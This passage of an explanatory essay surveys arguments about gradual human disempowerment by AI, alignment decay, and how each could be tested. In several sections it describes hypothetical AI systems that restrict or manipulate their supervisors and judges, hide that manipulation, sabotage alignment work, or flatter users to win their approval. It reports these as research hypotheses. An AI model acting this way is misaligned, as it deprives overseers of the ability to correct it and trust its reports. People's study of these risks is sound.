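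### What each side makes of dependence

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safer for AI to depend on people. Landry and Ellen argue that dependence protects us, because machines that need human workers can't let the world become unlivable for people. According to the 2026 post, dependence gives an AI system a reason to control us. A government persuaded by the first argument would try to keep people essential to every supply chain, but if the second is right, this could prolong the most dangerous period.

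They also disagree about control. The 2026 post assumes that controlling a complicated world is easier than predicting it, while Ellen argues that control requires prediction and fails as complexity grows. Each is probably right about a different kind of task. A farmer can water a field without forecasting the rain, but years of irrigation may leave unexpected salt in the soil. An AI system might likewise succeed in controlling its supervisors and then fail to control the side effects of its factories, so both dangers could be real.

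### Observations that would count against each argument

Ellen rules out the most direct test of substrate-needs convergence, which would be to build the machines and see whether people die. Researchers could still test the fifth premise on a small scale. They could run a sealed population of programs that copy and modify themselves, with safeguards in place, and measure what share of the harmful variants escape those safeguards as the population becomes larger and more complex. A share that kept falling as the safeguards grew along with the population would count against the premise. A defender could answer that a real machine economy is more complex than any experiment, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how much complexity was enough. Evidence that machines could stop growing and still outlast their competitors would count against the fourth premise.

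The 2026 post proposes training models to the same level of ability in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised learning. If the theory is right, the models trained by reinforcement learning should misbehave more, and more of their misbehaviour should target the people who judge them, for example by manipulating them instead of exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Equal results would count against the theory. But the post acknowledges a serious difficulty. A model able to manipulate its judges might also hide the manipulation, so finding none could mean either that the theory is wrong or that the model is good at hiding it.

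Testing a simple simulated agent that cannot deceive would avoid this difficulty. Experimenters could vary how much of the agent's reward depended on an unpredictable supervisor, and give the agent a way to restrict the supervisor's actions. If greater dependence did not lead the agent to restrict the supervisor more often, that would be evidence against the proposed mechanism. The agent would need an ordinary task, because an agent rewarded for predictability, as SMiRL agents are, would have a reason to restrict the supervisor from the start.

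## The argument that institutions would come to fit AI better than people

One of Ellen's arguments is that a factory can't go on poisoning the people around it, because it would run out of workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. If AI systems replace that participation, institutions may stop serving people even if no machine seizes power. The argument has five steps:

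1. People influence institutions by voting, buying and protesting, and also because institutions depend on their labour, taxes and attention.
2. As AI systems become cheaper and better than people at more tasks, competition pushes companies and governments to use AI instead, including to make decisions.
3. An institution that needs people less has less reason to serve them, and they have less power to change it.
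4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.
5. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process.

None of these steps requires a sudden jump in ability or an AI system that seeks power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term *permanent disempowerment* for cases where surviving people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered in this sense.

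### Taxes and political voice

Tax revenue is a good example of how the loop could work. Suppose AI doubles a country's income while wages fall by two thirds, and the government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits, at 20%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 36 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

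The government now has about 60% more money, but much less of it comes from people's work. If it has to choose between retraining the unemployed and building power stations for data centres, the power stations will do more for next year's revenue. More data centres lead to more automation, and wages fall again. Culture can strengthen this loop if AI systems also produce most of the news and entertainment, and people come to see the change as natural.

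*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' labour. It claims that most citizens of its three examples, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services, although citizens have little say in how they are governed. The comparison is better evidence that people can lose their political voice than that they will become poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This supports the paper's advice to pass new taxes on AI early, while governments still need their citizens.

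A feedback loop can reinforce a loss without making it grow forever. Suppose workers' economic influence falls by 10 points, this reduces their political influence by 5 points, and the resulting policies reduce their economic influence by another 4. If each later round is also 40% as large as the one before, the total economic loss levels off at about 17 points. For the loss to keep growing until something else stopped it, each round would have to be at least as large as the last. The argument for permanent disempowerment requires this stronger kind of loop, or a first loss so large that later ones hardly matter, and nobody has measured the size of these effects.

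*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the state and the economy. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The field experiments on X, Facebook and YouTube found much smaller effects, though no experiment lasted more than a few months.

### Owners and voters

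In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth. If AI systems do all the work and own nothing, all the income goes to the people who own them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could quickly build computers to run more of them, and competition might push wages down to the cost of running each system. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50%.

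Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group, and guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times more likely than everyone losing power to well-aligned AI. The difference between a small group holding power and everyone losing it might be small for most people, but it matters more for prevention, because a small group could choose to share its power.

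Defenders of the argument reply that ownership depends on the state. A worker whose savings are stolen can rebuild them from wages, but someone who lives entirely on investments or benefits cannot, so people without wages would need the state to protect their property much more reliably than it does now. They add that people can keep formal authority after losing real power. British tax officials work in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the taxes. Critics answer that English and French kings lost their power through civil war, revolution and the threat of more, not through a gradual change that nobody noticed.

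*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal form called the A-corp for AI agents, responds that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that people could still vote and regulate AI. This assumes that votes would still influence what governments do, which step 3 calls into question. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explicitly leaves AI takeover out of its survey of policies, because human redistribution policies would become irrelevant if AI systems captured all the capital. Redistribution can protect people from poverty while they control the government, but it can't guarantee that they will keep that control.

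### Would aligned assistants protect people?

Davidson also asks how the leaders of the most powerful countries and companies could lose control if they had truthful, highly capable assistants to warn them. These leaders would have strong reasons to listen, and they would be few enough to negotiate an agreement.

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit argues that if people had AI assistants, companies and states would have them too, and could afford more powerful ones. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large company, because the company also relies on human brains to think. A cheap AI assistant might have no chance of outwitting one that uses far more computing power. A company's assistants could also share information and follow a single plan, while the assistants of a million citizens would all have different instructions. Kulveit still thinks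 personal assistants would help, but that people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

One commenter suggests giving every citizen an equally capable representative, paid for by the government, and having the representatives debate under fixed rules like an enormous parliament. Another expects citizens' assistants could coordinate much better than people do now, as long as they shared some values. Researchers could settle part of this disagreement by having stronger and weaker AI systems negotiate over a sum of money and measuring how much the weaker system's client loses. If the loss nearly disappeared once the weaker system reached a certain level, cheap assistants would be good enough for most purposes. Kulveit's group began experiments on bargaining between AI systems but cut them back for lack of funding.

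A harder problem is that people may not want truthful assistants. In Davidson's strongest version of the argument, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers who increasingly prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who insist on the truth start fewer AI companies and use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would meanwhile be working on alignment. If they were aligned enough to make progress, later systems would be better aligned. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

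### Systematic Alignment Decay

These arguments are mostly about what institutions do. The philosopher Brendan Kelters makes a related claim about how AI systems themselves behave. In a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, he argues that AI systems will tend to treat people less well as they gain influence over the environment they share with them. He calls this process *Systematic Alignment Decay*.

The reasoning is evolutionary. AI systems and institutions follow norms, and the norms that help them succeed become more common. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* lists three reasons why a norm of helping someone else, even when the helper has no immediate use for them, might survive this selection:

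- **Brotherhood.** The two are related, so help for one also spreads the other's traits.
- **Benefiting.** The one who receives help supports the helper in return.
- **Bullying.** The one who wants help can make refusing it costly.

People and AI systems are not related, so only benefiting and bullying remain. Both require people to have power over the shared environment, and Kelters expects that power to decline as AI systems take over more roles.

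Some invented numbers show what the trade-off could look like. Suppose that people, if they had all the influence in society, could raise a company's income by 10% for treating them well, and that this reward shrinks in proportion to their influence. A helpful practice then survives only if it costs less than the reward:

| Practice | Cost, as a share of income | Human influence needed |
|---|---|---|
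| Correcting bills in the customer's favour | 0.5% | more than 5% |
| Keeping a phone line staffed by people | 2% | more than 20% |
| Leaving good farmland to farmers instead of building on it | 5% | more than 50% |

If people have 60% of the influence, all three practices pay for themselves. At 30%, companies that build on farmland do better than those that leave it alone. At 10%, companies also drop the phone line, and below 5%, correcting the bills no longer pays for itself.

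Kelters's claim is about where behaviour ends up, but getting there may take a long time. Suppose human influence falls to 15%. The phone line now costs 2% and brings in 1.5%, so companies that keep one grow about 0.5% more slowly each year. If these companies start with 90% of the market, their share takes 438 years to fall to half. Among AI systems that companies replace every month, the same disadvantage per replacement would take about 37 years to produce the same fall. Human influence could therefore drop below the necessary level decades before behaviour visibly changed, which illustrates Durham University's warning that a society could enter a disastrous state without knowing it. But slow selection would also leave a long time to pass laws.

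Laws could change the numbers in the table considerably. If breaking a rule cost a company all its income instead of a tenth, people would need only a tenth as much influence to protect each practice. Developers also choose how their systems behave and copy that behaviour into millions of users' assistants. Boudry and Friederich compare this choice to breeding docile dogs. Kelters replies that selection acts on institutions too. A government that enforces expensive protections may fall behind one that doesn't, and a careful developer may lose customers to a careless one. This reply is more convincing for companies than for countries, because companies often go bankrupt and countries rarely disappear.

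Durham University calls the decay "a reliable and predictable hazard" rather than a risk. It recommends "the less AI the better!" because nobody can say how much AI is too much. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its reliability depends on costs, rewards and rates of selection that nobody has measured. Some uses of AI also increase people's influence, such as when a tenant uses a chatbot to challenge an unlawful eviction, and a policy of cutting all AI would stop those too.

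### Why aligning each model may not be enough

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that society could be unsafe even if every AI system in it were aligned. One reason is that many institutions rely on the effort of making a submission to limit how many they have to process. Suppose a planning office can read 200 public comments a week, and writing one takes an evening. AI assistants cut this to a minute, and the office receives 5,000 a week. Every assistant has done what its user wanted, and no single comment is harmful. The office then uses its own AI system to summarise the comments, and officials stop reading them. Soon the office fits AI better than it fits people, because its system responds best to comments in the form that other AI systems produce, and a resident who writes without AI has little chance of being noticed.

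Großmann also argues that alignment doesn't *compose*, meaning that aligned parts may not form an aligned whole. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which organisations made up of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. De Marzo and colleagues found that a group of agents that tend to conform can settle on the opposite of the position each would take by default. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

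The claim that alignment is insufficient is easy to accept, though Großmann agrees that alignment is still useful for controlling risk. It is harder to say how much danger would remain, because that depends on what "aligned" means. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment becomes much less likely if AI systems do what their developers want and resolve conflicts sensibly. Defenders of the argument think it could happen anyway, because a government's AI system might be faithful to the government as an institution rather than to any of the people in it.

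Großmann advises defining the target before judging the results. If we call a system misaligned only after finding that it contributed to harm, then alignment prevents all harm by definition, and we learn nothing about the world from the claim. Even a target set in advance can change. People who are used to AI systems making decisions may start to approve of it, and a system that learns from their approval would then seem better aligned than before.

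### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

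Resistance could greatly weaken the loop between wages and politics. If workers won back half of each economic loss through strikes and elections, the total loss in the earlier example would be about 6 points instead of 17. The usual reply is that strikes work because someone needs the strikers. Institutions adapted to earlier technologies, but those technologies replaced some workers and left employers and governments dependent on others, so this is weaker evidence about a technology that could replace nearly everyone. Großmann makes a similar reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will pass through people and institutions. He agrees, but points out that the institutions themselves will change in response to AI.

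Davidson thinks that a gradual process at least gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes why they might not. In its scenario, set around 2049, governments keep rushing to rescue industries that visibly collapse, while people slowly lose their economic role. There are still elections, but representatives mostly approve what AI systems recommend. The scenario isn't evidence, although governments have neglected other slow problems.

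Jedlička adds that expectations about AI could cause upheaval before the technology does, as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might even prevent it by provoking resistance. This possibility makes the theory hard to test, because if people kept their influence, its defenders could say that the warning had worked.

Davidson also complains that the argument is too abstract to assess. He asks for specific harmful actions that institutions would have strong incentives to take, such as ending food production, and an estimate of how strong those incentives would be. The tax example suggests that as the share of revenue from wages falls, governments should become less likely to adopt policies that most voters support. Researchers could test this by comparing regions where automation reduced that share by different amounts, as long as they allowed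 for other differences between the regions. If governments remained just as responsive to voters, that would count against step 3.

### Measuring the loss of influence

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt at measurement so far, studies individual users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper describes a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

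A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the model would rate a conversation as severe if the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. The results included:

| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
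|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |

The problem was much more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of it, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the chatbot had written them and later regretted it.

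These figures could be too high or too low. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because it counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". The two middle rows are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets taking advice may never come back to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had chosen to rate. Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which is some evidence for Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer flattering assistants. Because developers use people's ratings to train later models, a loop could form.

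None of this measures people's influence over institutions. Someone could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values while living under a government that ignored them. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection in that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If the work people did with AI reflected human values less well, important work would drift away from those values long before AI systems could do that work by themselves. Testing this would require comparing what such teams produce with what their members say they want.

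### Proposed responses

A government could begin by measuring people's influence over its decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence, but only as a way of thinking about the problem. Anyone assigning real scores would first have to decide which kinds of influence matter, and whose. A city where a few company directors had great influence and everyone else had none might get the same average score as one where everyone had a little.

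One safeguard is to reserve important decisions for people, though a signature doesn't prove that a person made the decision. A benefits office could test this by occasionally inserting a deliberate mistake into an AI system's recommendations and correcting it before it affected anyone. If officials approved nearly all the mistakes, they would have only nominal control. Requiring officials to write down their own judgment before seeing the recommendation might help, though it would take up some of the time the system was meant to save.

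Other proposals aim to limit dependence on AI. Kelters would have much less AI, and token taxes would make it more expensive to use. Davidson warns that keeping people in control could be a grave mistake if aligned AI systems would make better and less selfish decisions. Dependence doesn't always lead to a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of patients relying on doctors for prescriptions and expert advice. Medicine has responded by training doctors in ethics and making patients' autonomy a central principle. But patients can usually find another doctor, and doctors need patients, whereas the worry about AI is that institutions would no longer need people at all.

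That makes it important to keep alternatives working. Krakovna and colleagues have designed AI agents that try to stay able to do other tasks later. Großmann reports that this can reduce side effects in controlled settings but would be much harder in an open society. Institutions can take a simpler approach and practise the alternatives. Many hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail. A tax office could process a small share of its returns without AI every month, so that some staff always know how, and record how long the work takes.
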